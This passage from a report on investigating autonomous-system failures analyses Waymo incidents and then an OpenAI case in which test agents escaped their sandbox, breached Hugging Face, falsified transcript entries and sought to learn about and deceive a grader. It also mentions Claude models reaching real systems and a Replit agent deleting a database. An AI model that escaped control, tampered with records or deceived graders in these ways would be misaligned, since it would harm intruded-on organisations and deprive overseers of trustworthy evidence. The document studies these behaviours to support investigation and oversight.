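Even if the fix worked perfectly, it could not have prevented the 12 January incident as the NTSB describes it. The fix addressed the software's tendency to classify the car as blocking the bus. In the January incident, on East Oltorf Street, the car sent a question and acted on the answer it received. Bus cameras would show much the same thing in both cases, a car that stops and then leaves too early, so a list of filmed violations can mix failures that need different repairs. To judge the fix, NHTSA has to sort the later incidents by cause, which it can do only with Waymo's logs.

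Investigators could also make the opposite mistake and blame remote agents for the whole series of incidents. The NTSB has described one wrong answer from an agent. It mentions the incident of 14 January but does not say whether an agent was involved, and in November 2026 it was still investigating.

### Mapping who controls what

Traditional safety analysis looks for parts that break. On 12 January perhaps none did. The car's question reached the agent, the answer reached the car, and the car acted on it. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed, is a way of finding such hazards before deployment. It treats safety as a matter of control, and a controller can be a person, a team or a program. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, sets out its four stages:

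1. The analysts list the losses they want to avoid and the hazards, or dangerous states of the system, that could lead to them. They turn each hazard into a constraint, such as "the car must not pass a school bus while its stop arms are out".
2. They draw a map of the controllers, the commands that each one gives and the feedback that each one receives.
3. For every command, they ask whether it could cause a hazard if the controller fails to give it, gives it when it is unsafe, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keeps it up for too long or too short a time.
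4. They work out scenarios in which a controller might do this, for example because its feedback is wrong.

This kind of analysis could have identified the remote agent's wrong answer in Austin as a risk beforehand. Mylius applies STPA to an AI company whose own AI agent might steal its code, and the resulting list of dangers includes a human auditor checking malicious work and passing it as trustworthy. Someone who went through the same four questions for Waymo's remote agents would soon have written down "agent answers 'No' when the signals are active". If Waymo's own hazard analysis had such a line, the wrong answer was a risk the company had identified but not controlled.

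STPA apparently doesn't take a prohibitive amount of effort. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects and concludes that an analysis at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That figure is probably too high, because engineers who already know about an incident may find its cause easier to spot.

Leveson's method for analyzing an accident afterwards, CAST (causal analysis based on systems theory), uses the same kind of map. For each controller, investigators ask what it was responsible for, what it did, and what information or beliefs made this seem reasonable at the time. They then look for weaknesses in the connections between controllers. CAST is meant to keep an investigation from ending with whoever made the last mistake. The NTSB took a similar approach in Tempe when it went from the safety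 driver to Uber's management.

### CAST applied to 12 January

The following analysis is this report's illustration, based on public evidence, and not a finding by the NTSB, NHTSA or Waymo. The loss to avoid is an injured child, and the constraint is that the car must stay stopped until the bus has turned off its lights and retracted its stop arms.

| Controller | What it did | Feedback it had | What investigators would need to find out |
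|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Stopped, asked, then passed the bus | Its own sensors and the agent's "No" | Did it still detect the stop arms when it moved off? |
| Remote agent | Answered "No" | The question and whatever the screen showed | Were the lights and stop arms visible on the screen? |
| Managers of remote assistance | Trained the agents and designed their work | Unknown | Does anyone check answers against later video? |
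| Waymo's engineers and safety committees | Repaired one mechanism and kept the cars running at school times | Field monitoring, citations, the district's letters | Did the review in the autumn consider wrong answers from agents? |
| NHTSA | Asked for data, including data on remote assistance | Waymo's reports, the district's letters, news reports | Had it received any of that data by 12 January? |
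| Austin school district | Reported violations, issued tickets and asked Waymo to stay away at school times | Video from its buses | Who, if anyone, could have ordered Waymo to stop? |

The connection between the agent and the software seems to be the weakest. The car's uncertainty was useful information, and a one-word reply removed it. Companies tend to stress that their remote staff do not drive. The truck company Aurora, for example, told a Senate inquiry that its specialists provide "additional human context" when a truck requests it. The distinction may matter in law, but the agent in Novi sent the car past the bus by providing only context.

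Waymo could require a second agent to agree, or let a car proceed after an agent's "No" only if the car's own sensors detect no stop arm. Either change would leave more cars standing in the road unnecessarily. Waymo described similar delays in a filing to California's utilities regulator about a power cut on 20 December. Its cars sometimes request confirmation from an agent before crossing a junction with dead traffic lights, and wait for the reply. When requests surged that evening, replies took longer. A software fix that made cars hesitate more around buses could cause the same problem on a smaller scale, because each hesitation can lead to another request to an agent.

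Another weakness in the map is that the district had good independent evidence but no obvious way to stop the cars. According to St-Pierre, it issued Waymo several $300 tickets. Beyond that, it could write letters and report violations. Waymo could take its cars off the road at school times, but it would lose fares by doing so. Koopman suggests that outsiders should have a part in such decisions, or that driverless fleets should get penalty points as human drivers do.

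A drawback of CAST is that it doesn't show which shortcomings made a difference. Every row of the table yields a plausible one, but on the public evidence, only the first two rows have a clear causal connection to what happened. The map also leaves out the five human drivers who passed the same bus. They had no remote agent to mislead them, so the NTSB may want to know whether something about this wide, undivided street leads drivers to think they needn't stop. The driver behind the Waymo may simply have copied it.

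### The collision in Santa Monica

Eleven days later, on 23 January 2026, another Waymo with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of the last of five vehicles queuing at a stop sign and hurried across the road, passing in front of that vehicle and behind a large SUV. The Waymo was coming the other way at 17 mph. It braked but hit her with its front right corner. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

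In this account, a remote agent in Novi was also involved, but only after the impact, when the agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. No remote agent gave the car a wrong answer before the collision, and there is no sign so far that the software failed to recognise the girl. The dispute is about whether the car was going too fast for the place and the time of day.

Waymo's *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the software detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed the car from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. It also says that, according to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Like Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash, this estimate is a counterfactual produced by the company whose product is under investigation.

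Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the model's assumptions. A car that brakes steadily at a rate a from speed v₀ has, after a distance d, a speed v given by

v² = v₀² − 2ad

If the software and the human driver both start at 17 mph, brake at 7 m/s² and reach the girl at the same point, a car that hits her at 6 mph has braked for 3.6 metres and one that hits her at 14 mph has braked for 1.3 metres. A car travelling at 17 mph covers the difference in 0.3 seconds, so on these assumptions Waymo's comparison implies that a human would have begun to brake 0.3 seconds later than the software did. That is quite believable, but if the human reacted a tenth of a second faster than the model assumes, the impact speed would fall from 14 mph to about 12 mph.

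The starting speed matters more. With the same brakes and any realistic reaction time, a driver going 12 mph when the girl came into view at the same distance would have stopped before reaching her. Waymo's figure compares reactions after she appeared, and seems to assume that the human driver started at the same speed as the car. It cannot show whether a careful person would have driven at 17 mph past a line of cars outside a school at drop-off time.

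NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) says the investigation will examine whether the car kept to the speed limits and whether it showed appropriate caution, given the children, the crossing guard and the double-parked vehicles nearby. The limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier, a distance a car covers in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph. The NTSB's preliminary report does not give the car's speed inside the 15 mph zone.

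To check Waymo's comparison, an outsider would need the car's speed for the whole block, the raw sensor data to judge when the girl first became visible, and the reaction time and braking that the model assigns to a human. Peer review of the model does not cover the inputs Waymo used for this crash. With this information, anyone could rerun the comparison at several starting speeds, including the 15 mph limit that had applied a moment before.

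## How AI laboratories investigated their own agents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. To explain the incident, OpenAI had to deal with a much larger record than the one question and one-word reply that had led a Waymo to drive past a school bus in Austin six months earlier. Its agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files.

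The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a string of characters, called a flag, as proof. In some tasks, contrary to the developers' intent, the specified flaw could not lead to the flag. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

Two accounts of the incident came out on 26 August 2026. One is OpenAI's own technical report. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examines what the agents wrote to one another and to themselves. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI drew on their findings, but they did not see its report before publication, and checking it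 was not part of their task.

### Half the evidence at each company

Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to find out whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July a monitoring tool detected unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. Responders traced it to ExploitGym but saw no connection with Hugging Face. They discovered the connection on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

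OpenAI had earlier chances to notice. On 27 June, an alert led its responders to the test and to an improvised message board the agents were using, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. About a week later, the agents' activity disabled an internal service, and responders found that somebody had taken control of it. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. Its incident response leaders did not yet understand what the message board meant.

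OpenAI has since expanded its use of software that reads its agents' reasoning and alerts staff. It says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, but staff also received an alert on 27 June and let the run continue. Under a new rule, staff should pause a run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule may therefore matter as much as the software.

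OpenAI is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents, and its report contains much more about what the agents did than about why its staff let the run continue.

### How the outside sample grew

Wijk and colleagues planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices and ended up spending six, over three visits. Their evidence changed a good deal in that time:

| Visit | Agent transcripts | Message-board entries | State of the inquiry |
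|---|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | About 150,000, then 1.2 million | Too little time with the fuller data for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | The transcripts turned out to hold a minority of the relevant activity |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | Nearly complete; the team could match messages to the agents that wrote them |

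A transcript is the record of one agent's run, including its commands, the results and the full text of its reasoning. OpenAI had picked the first sets by searching for signs of the break-in, which is a good way to find the agents most involved but can easily miss those that planned or helped in other ways. OpenAI later estimated that the 285 transcripts held about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. For the third visit, it instead supplied every transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the main message board.

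To check how much of the board's activity the transcripts covered, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the board and had software search the transcripts for the moment an agent wrote each one. The software found that moment for 93 messages, and for six others it found only the likely author. The team concluded that the agents in its set accounted for "well over 95%" of the relevant activity on the board. That is slightly too confident, since 99 successes in 100 could also come from a true share of about 94.5 per cent. Still, few accident investigators have such a complete record or measure how complete it is.

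The larger set also allowed the team to correct mistakes. "PHASEONE", which appeared all over the message board, was the name of two agents, one that had founded the board and another that organised much of the work. The team had first taken it for a stage in a joint project.

More seriously, the team found on its third visit that agents had tampered with the evidence. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained entries that misstated a command or its result. The false entries the team found were all small, obvious tests, and an earlier search for deception had missed them. If the inquiry had ended after two days as planned, the team would have treated the transcripts as a true record of what the agents did.

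### What OpenAI did not hand over

The outside team had no legal power to demand anything. It could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems itself. It spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI agreed that the inquiry would not cover how well the company's safeguards worked, how far the break-in extended, how good OpenAI's own investigation was, or how the behaviour had arisen in training.

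OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published account. Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they mark in the text. The private version contained more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty verbatim passages, with others paraphrased. This loss matters when the question is what an agent meant, because outside readers cannot check a paraphrase against the original.

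METR takes no payment for such work, though OpenAI supplied about $400,000 of computing for the analysis. The team also admits that some of its decisions about wording and redactions were affected by its wish not to discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, but it stands by its conclusions. The admission is to its credit, but it suggests that readers should be more cautious about the account's tone than about its counts.

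Anthropic has offered METR broader terms for an investigation of its own models. In evaluations of hacking ability, Claude models had reached real systems after Anthropic told them they were in a simulation without internet access. METR will have eight weeks, which both sides can agree to extend, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. METR will also be able to read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, without which it couldn't tell whether the models had behaved that way for months.

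### Reading more than anyone can read

Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model processes. Even if each transcript were only one million tokens long, a person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need more than thirty years to read them all. The message board also held about 63,000 messages and some 6,000 files, which the agents had split into over a million pieces.

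Wijk and colleagues therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. They ran 12 searches across the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as helping other agents or deceiving people. For each search, a model listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent read the top-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, and wrote a summary. The three investigators then checked what they could, but the summaries alone came to well over a thousand pages.

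The readers made mistakes that took some time to notice. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most such errors. They also say that without AI they could not have done the work in the time they had.

Another problem is that the model that read the transcripts was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which made up about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. The rest were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The team saw no sign that the readers lied, but it could not rule this out. Having another developer's model read at least a sample of the transcripts would have been an obvious check, though OpenAI might not have allowed a competitor's model to see them.

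OpenAI's own review was larger and used similar methods to look for misbehaviour in millions of training and evaluation runs. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic also reviewed its old transcripts. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how this review revealed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to TechSpot, the review covered 141,006 runs and the incidents occurred in six of them, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including any of the six.

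### The reasoning trace as a witness

A reasoning trace is the closest thing an AI agent has to a flight recorder for its decisions, and it is recorded before anyone starts investigating. In the July incident, the trace explained something that the agents' actions alone would probably never have revealed.

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had a way to obtain flags without using the specified flaw. They could have submitted those flags and passed, but they spent days on elaborate schemes that led to the attack on Hugging Face. According to Wijk and colleagues, the traces show that the agents did this because they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would review their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn about this check, which, as far as the team could establish, OpenAI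 did not run.

An investigator with only server logs could hardly have guessed this. Hugging Face, which presumably worked from its own systems' records, had published its findings by late July. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write them, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was finding out what it could do. That was a fair reading of the behaviour and is consistent with the traces, but Hugging Face's servers held no record of the mistaken idea about the grader.

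The traces also show that the agents understood the rules. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but these doubts seldom changed what they did. One agent refused to take part, and another held back from the most destructive steps. One that continued gave its reason as "task impossible, peers doing it." A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

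This testimony is better than most, partly because the agents' conduct often fitted their stated reasons. For example, the agent that organised much of the work wrote that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to its own test. It assigned others to look for the connection and seems to have dropped the subject when they found none, though its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time. A search also found no attempts by the agents to falsify their reasoning, although they tried hard to falsify the record of their actions. One agent seemed unsure whether their reasoning was recorded, writing, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?"

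The agents may have been candid in their reasoning traces partly because they did not expect a grader to read them. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this could come from OpenAI's policy of trying not to train its models on the content of their reasoning. If a developer did reward or punish that content, a model could learn to leave out evidence of misconduct while behaving as before. OpenAI now plans to monitor reasoning in all work where a model has access to tools. Monitoring alone does not make the traces less reliable as evidence, but using the results to train models might.

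A trace can also be incomplete when the agent did not intend to hide anything. Most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because the computer it was running on had been reset to an earlier state. The transcripts were also hard to interpret because the agents wrote in a compressed private shorthand. The team marks some of its paraphrases as uncertain because it could not tell what a phrase meant.

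It is also unclear whether what the model wrote influenced what it did. Experiments on driving models had reached different answers for different models, but nobody has run such an experiment on the July traces. A simple design would be to give the same model the same tasks, tell half the copies that no grader will read their transcripts, and see whether those copies still try to deceive one. If they handed in their flags without attempting deception, the result would support the stated motive. But OpenAI had taken the model out of use.

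The traces are therefore more reliable as evidence of what agents wrote than of what they left out. Wijk and colleagues found that agents reasoned constantly about getting past automated security checks but only rarely, and weakly, about hiding from people. Explicit statements support the first finding, while the second depends on how little AI readers found when they searched the transcripts. That search had known gaps, and the team says that stronger examples could exist.

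### Where the two accounts differ

OpenAI and the outside team agree on the main events but disagree, or seem to, on several points that matter for preventing a repeat.

The most important disagreement is about motive. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking online for the solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the grader worked. Wijk's team used software to label the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It labeled 97 agents as seeking information about the grader and 89 as seeking solutions or records of other attempts. When limited to one main reason per agent, it labeled about 60 as seeking information about the grader and about 30 as seeking solutions or records. The team had no time to check the labels closely and found the two motives hard to separate.

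More evidence supports the outside team's version, but OpenAI also reports attempts to trick the grader, so the two accounts may differ only in emphasis. The difference still affects the remedy. A developer worried about agents searching for solutions would keep solutions off the internet, but that would do little about agents that already have the flag and are trying to find out whether they will be believed.

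The two accounts of tampering are harder to reconcile. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI had given them. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors read some other log, or if OpenAI meant only attempts to rewrite the record afterwards, which the outside team never saw succeed. Somebody should settle this, because the new monitoring system reads an agent's reasoning along with its actions and therefore depends on the recorded actions being real.

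The accounts also give different times for the start of the message board on 8 July. OpenAI puts the first confirmed post at 16:01, and the outside team puts the first message on the main board at about 23:00. They probably define the start differently. In the outside team's account, the agent that founded the board had been making test entries for seven hours before it used one to ask for help. A server log would show the tests and the request for help as the same kind of entry, and only the trace shows when the agent began to write for other agents.

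The share of impossible tasks is uncertain. OpenAI found that no model had ever given a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, which is good evidence that agents turned to it because their tasks were hopeless. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the test's developers that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks, or at least 269, are impossible by the intended route. If the estimate is right, models must have got correct answers to at least 70 of these tasks by some other route, which would make past scores on the test doubtful.

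### Questioning the model afterwards

Nobody could interview the model that carried out most of the attack, and for now nobody can examine it. OpenAI told the outside team that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access", so even OpenAI's own researchers could not use it. This is a defensible way to treat a model that has just broken into another company, and it preserves the model as evidence, much as the police kept the Key Largo car's computers.

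Interviewing the language model would have been less useful than it sounds, because a newly started copy has no memory of what other copies did in July. It would have to read the transcripts and infer a motive, as any outsider would. Its account could also change with the questions, as the university laboratory agent's account did.

The AI readers came close to testing this, because GPT-5.6 Sol was in effect reporting on its own kind. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted something malicious to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the reader's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The agent had obtained approval from the other agents on the message board. When the team asked a second reader to review the case, it cited this approval as a reason the first reader might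 have made the behaviour sound too worrying.

Both readers repeated a justification from the transcript as though it were a fact about the case, apparently without lying, and a model asked to explain its own conduct could easily do the same. Such an account can still suggest where to look in the logs, but an investigator who uses it in place of the logs is relying on the source most sympathetic to the agent.

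### The order in which evidence disappears

Investigators of ordinary computer crime collect the most short-lived evidence first, because it will be gone by the time they have dealt with the rest. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar order for AI systems, from the quickest to decay to the slowest:

| | Evidence | What determines whether an investigator gets it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Working memory of the chips that run the model | The next calculation may overwrite it; recovery usually needs instruments installed beforehand |
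| 2 | Context window, meaning all the text the model had before it | Usually lost when the request ends, unless the operator logs it |
| 3 | Messages and tool requests in transit | Someone must already be capturing network traffic |
| 4 | Memory of the host computer and the software that runs the agent | Recoverable in principle, but good tools are lacking |
| 5 | Logs of requests and responses | Usually recoverable if logging was on |
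| 6 | Document stores that the model consults | They survive but keep changing |
| 7 | Records of an agent's actions, and its saved notes | They survive if the agent's software keeps them |
| 8 | The model's weights | Stable, but only their holder can examine them |
| 9 | Training data and the history of the training | The most stable, and usually held by the developer alone |

OpenAI did unusually well on the upper half of the list because it had kept over a thousand long transcripts with the reasoning intact, but some of the other records were lost. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, so the order of events across hundreds of agents was unclear. Wijk and colleagues estimated the missing times from moments when an agent checked a clock or received a dated reply from a server, assuming that it worked at a steady pace between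 those moments. They tested this method by hiding known times and estimating them. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8 per cent were within five minutes, though the worst was off by about nine hours.

Repairs also left gaps in the evidence. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the system that hosted the first message boards. OpenAI says it preserved the old system's storage, but the outside team saw only one transcript from before the change and none of the messages from late June and early July. OpenAI copied the later message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control of its systems that they could have edited or deleted entries. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that the agents changed anything important.

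Dehghantanha and Homayoun conclude from their list that only those who prepared for the fastest-decaying evidence can get it, while the longest-lasting evidence stays with the developer. They argue that the party first harmed by an AI system therefore often has the least access to the evidence that would best explain the harm. Their position paper does not survey cases to support this argument, but the July incident fits it. Hugging Face could see what had happened on its own servers, but the traces, the model and its training were all at OpenAI. The public learned about them because OpenAI chose to publish and to give three outsiders access.

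But the argument is not a reason to dismiss the victim's records. Hugging Face disclosed its incident before OpenAI had identified its own agents as a possible cause, and comparing the two companies' findings established the connection.

### Proving which model did it

An investigator who gets access to a model still has to know that it is the same version that was running when the system acted. In the example of the financial advisory firm, the regulator could not know this after the provider's update. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the missing safeguard "model version attestation". It would be a verifiable, time-stamped link between a system's action and the exact model, settings, reference documents and other conditions at the time.

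A developer can already calculate a cryptographic checksum, or hash, of a model's weights and sign it digitally. If the system stored a signed hash with every run, an investigator could later check whether the model available to them was the one that ran. This would work only if the developer couldn't replace the signature unnoticed. Even if the hashes matched, the model might not behave the same way again, because most systems choose their words partly at random.

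In the July incident, the outside team relied on OpenAI's word for much of this. The team wrote several times that OpenAI had "attested" to something, such as that the transcripts were unredacted. It used the word in its ordinary sense, to mean an assurance from the party that held the records. The team had good reason to believe these assurances were honest, and it tested the ones it could.

An honest developer can also lose track of its models. By 23 July, OpenAI had reported that it had shut down all work with the family of research models involved. It later found another version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July.

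### From the incident back to the training

The transcripts show what the agents did with an impossible task but not why they were so ready to go outside the rules. That is a question about training, the last item on the list, which the outside team had agreed not to examine. Only OpenAI could examine it.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time stamp, but the site offered no way to set one. The agent broke through a restriction on its computer, changed the time and received its reward. OpenAI found that such probing became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model. In the same run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly level, but more serious cases, such as agents passing on data they were not supposed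 to share, rose sharply.

This mechanism is plausible, and some measurements support it. The agents had learned in training that a blocked task may have a way round it, and that other agents may have left something useful in a shared system. Yet the rising rates show only that the behaviour became more common during training, not which exercises caused it or whether the agents would have left Hugging Face alone if OpenAI had removed the faulty exercises.

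The Decoder reports that METR thinks investigators in a fuller inquiry should be able to run classifiers over the training data to learn how often similar incidents occurred there. Ablation tests would be better still. In these, researchers remove part of the data, train the model again and see whether the behaviour changes. The logic is the same as removing obstacles from a simulated crash, but this would be far more expensive because each rerun means training a model. Investigators would probably have to use smaller models and hope that the result carries over.

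OpenAI tested an easier change, which was to run the models with the instructions and software of its commercial products. Their tendency to compromise systems during ExploitGym fell to less than a hundredth of its level in preliminary experiments. This result is useful for customers, but it suggests that the instructions suppressed a tendency that remained in the model, so an explanation of where the tendency came from is still needed.

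### What 487 public records can tell

Most failures of AI agents get no such inquiry, and the public learns about them from news stories, company notices and researchers' blogs. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) catalogued these reports in *The Agent Incident Registry*. They searched 17 kinds of source, found 602 candidates and merged duplicates, which left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026. Each record needs a retrievable source and a word-for-word quotation that supports it. They set aside another 52 leads that did not meet these requirements.

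The registry separates harm that happened from demonstrations that harm was possible. Realised harm includes a July 2025 incident in which a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after repeated instructions not to change anything. In June 2025, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data, which counts as a demonstration because no customer is known to have suffered. Of the 487 records, 184 involve realised harm.

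Kumar and colleagues stress that the 38 per cent share is not a failure rate. It depends on who publishes. Researchers' demonstrations and responsible disclosures make up 285 of the records and almost never involve harm. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself took the action, harm occurred in 24 per cent, or 40 per cent excluding the ten websites that supplied the most records. Nobody knows how many agents ran without incident. The compilers' employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that they disclose.

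The registry is more useful for showing what kinds of failure occur. In 92 of the records, no attacker was involved, and 87 of those involved real harm. The Hugging Face attack was this type of failure on OpenAI's side, since no outsider prompted the agents to attack. Kumar and colleagues compared their records with InjecAgent, a widely used safety test for agents in which all 1,054 cases begin with an attacker's hidden instruction. A developer could therefore pass the whole test without learning what its agents do when a task is impossible and no attacker is involved.

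The registry contains little information that would help explain the events it records. An event involving 1,200 agents would get one record, the same as an event involving a single agent. In 390 of the 487 records, the sources do not show whether any safeguard held or failed. The agent's level of access to its tools is listed as "unknown" in all 487.

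## What laws and standards require systems to record

The registry of AI agent failures lacks detail partly because hardly any law yet obliges a company to log what its agents do, let alone publish it. The rules for cars are further along. The main rules differ in what a system must store, for how long, who may read the record and whether it includes reasons:

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it requires | How long | Who may read it | Reasons |
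|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157, for automated lane keeping | In force since January 2021 | Time-stamped entries for changes of control, emergency manoeuvres and collisions | Until newer entries replace them | National law decides | Codes, mostly for changes of control |
| UN Regulation 185, for automated driving in general | Not yet in force | Similar entries, plus continuous data and images around a crash | A defined period | Authorised parties, through an interface built to a public standard | Mainly events and measurements |
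| US Standing General Order | In force since June 2021, amended in June 2025 | Crash reports, but no recorder | Sets deadlines for reports, not storage | The regulator, with an edited version for the public | The company's own narrative |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk AI | Start agreed for December 2027 and August 2028 | Automatic event logs and reports of serious incidents | Logs for at least six months | The companies that hold them, and authorities on request | Not required in the logs |

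### The recorder in Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that drive a car within its lane on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The United Nations lists 57 parties to it. Each car with such a system must have a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). According to the regulation's text, as reproduced by the car-industry site MarkLines, automated driving may switch on only if the DSSAD is working.

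The recorder makes an entry whenever the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts or ends an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or has a severe failure. Each entry gives the date and time to the second, and an investigator must be able to identify the software version that was running. This legal requirement is a limited form of the version attestation that Dehghantanha and Homayoun find missing in AI investigations. The regulation also requires protection against tampering but lets the manufacturer choose the method.

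Some entries include a coded reason. When the system asks the driver to take over, the code shows whether the cause was a fault, an unbuckled driver, or an unplanned event. The entry for an emergency manoeuvre has no such code, so an investigator cannot learn from it why the car braked.

This falls short of the recorder's original purpose. In 2021 the co-chair of the UN working group on recorders described it as recording data "to establish the cause of any crash" and the status of the system and the driver (Doherty (2021), in *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD*), but Regulation 157 mostly requires recording the status.

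The regulation sets no fixed storage period. When the memory is full, new entries overwrite the oldest. According to a footnote, a UN working party is considering a capacity of 2,500 time stamps, which would correspond to six months of use at about 14 a day. The record of a serious crash should survive because a wrecked car stops making entries, but a car that hits someone and drives on will eventually overwrite the record of the collision.

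National law determines who may have the data. Anyone entitled to it can read it through the car's ordinary diagnostic port, using instructions that the manufacturer must supply. That would have helped the families in the Key Largo case, who depended on Tesla to find its own file.

### Regulation 185 and China's standard

In June 2026, UN News (2026) announced common rules for automated vehicles, including a recorder whose safety-relevant data is "available for oversight". The rules are not yet law. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of draft Regulation 185 on 30 July, and they have six months to object. The regulation will enter into force when that period ends in late January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

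The new regulation covers vehicles from small four-wheelers to heavy trucks, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. Its recorder does more than Regulation 157's. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* summarises the UN guidance behind it, which combines time-stamped events with continuous data on the vehicle's motion and sensors during a triggering event such as a collision. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the working group also agreed to require images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after. In Tempe, Uber's car first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, so a window of that length would have covered the whole period from detection to impact.

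These records matter more under the new regulation because, if a manufacturer gets approval largely by arguing that its vehicle is safe, records from real incidents are among the few things that can prove the argument wrong. Japan's representative explained in March 2026 that the drafts rely less on fixed tests with pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety management, its written case that the vehicle is safe, and monitoring on the road (GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026)).

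For some time, cars approved under Regulation 157 may keep using the recorder that captures less data. Sweden has asked whether the UN intends to align the old provisions with the new ones, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

China's mandatory national standard for the same kind of recorder, GB 44497-2024, has applied to newly approved vehicle types since 1 January 2026. It too combines single time-stamped events with stretches of continuous data, which the car saves when it collides or nearly collides. Near misses are useful to investigators because they show the same faults as crashes and happen more often. China is also writing a wider regulation on automated driving, which its representative said in January is based on the UN draft, with more detailed provisions.

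A parallel UN global technical regulation exists for countries such as the United States that do not use UN approvals. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is only expected to start the process of adopting some or all of it, and may give notice that it cannot.

### One motorway crash under both UN rules

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at night at 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second. A van has broken down in its lane, and the van's driver is standing behind it. The car brakes hard, the woman in the driver's seat grabs the wheel and swerves, and the car hits the man and injures him. Under Regulation 157, the recorder would contain something like this:

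| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 21:40:12 | System activated |
| 22:14:05 | Start of emergency manoeuvre |
| 22:14:06 | System deactivated: driver overrode the steering; end of emergency manoeuvre |
| 22:14:07 | Detected collision |

If the recorder drops fractions of a second, entries stamped two seconds apart may describe events that happened anywhere from one to three seconds apart. At its original speed, the car would cover 30 metres in one second and 90 in three, so an investigator could not tell whether it began braking far too late or early enough that it should nearly have stopped.

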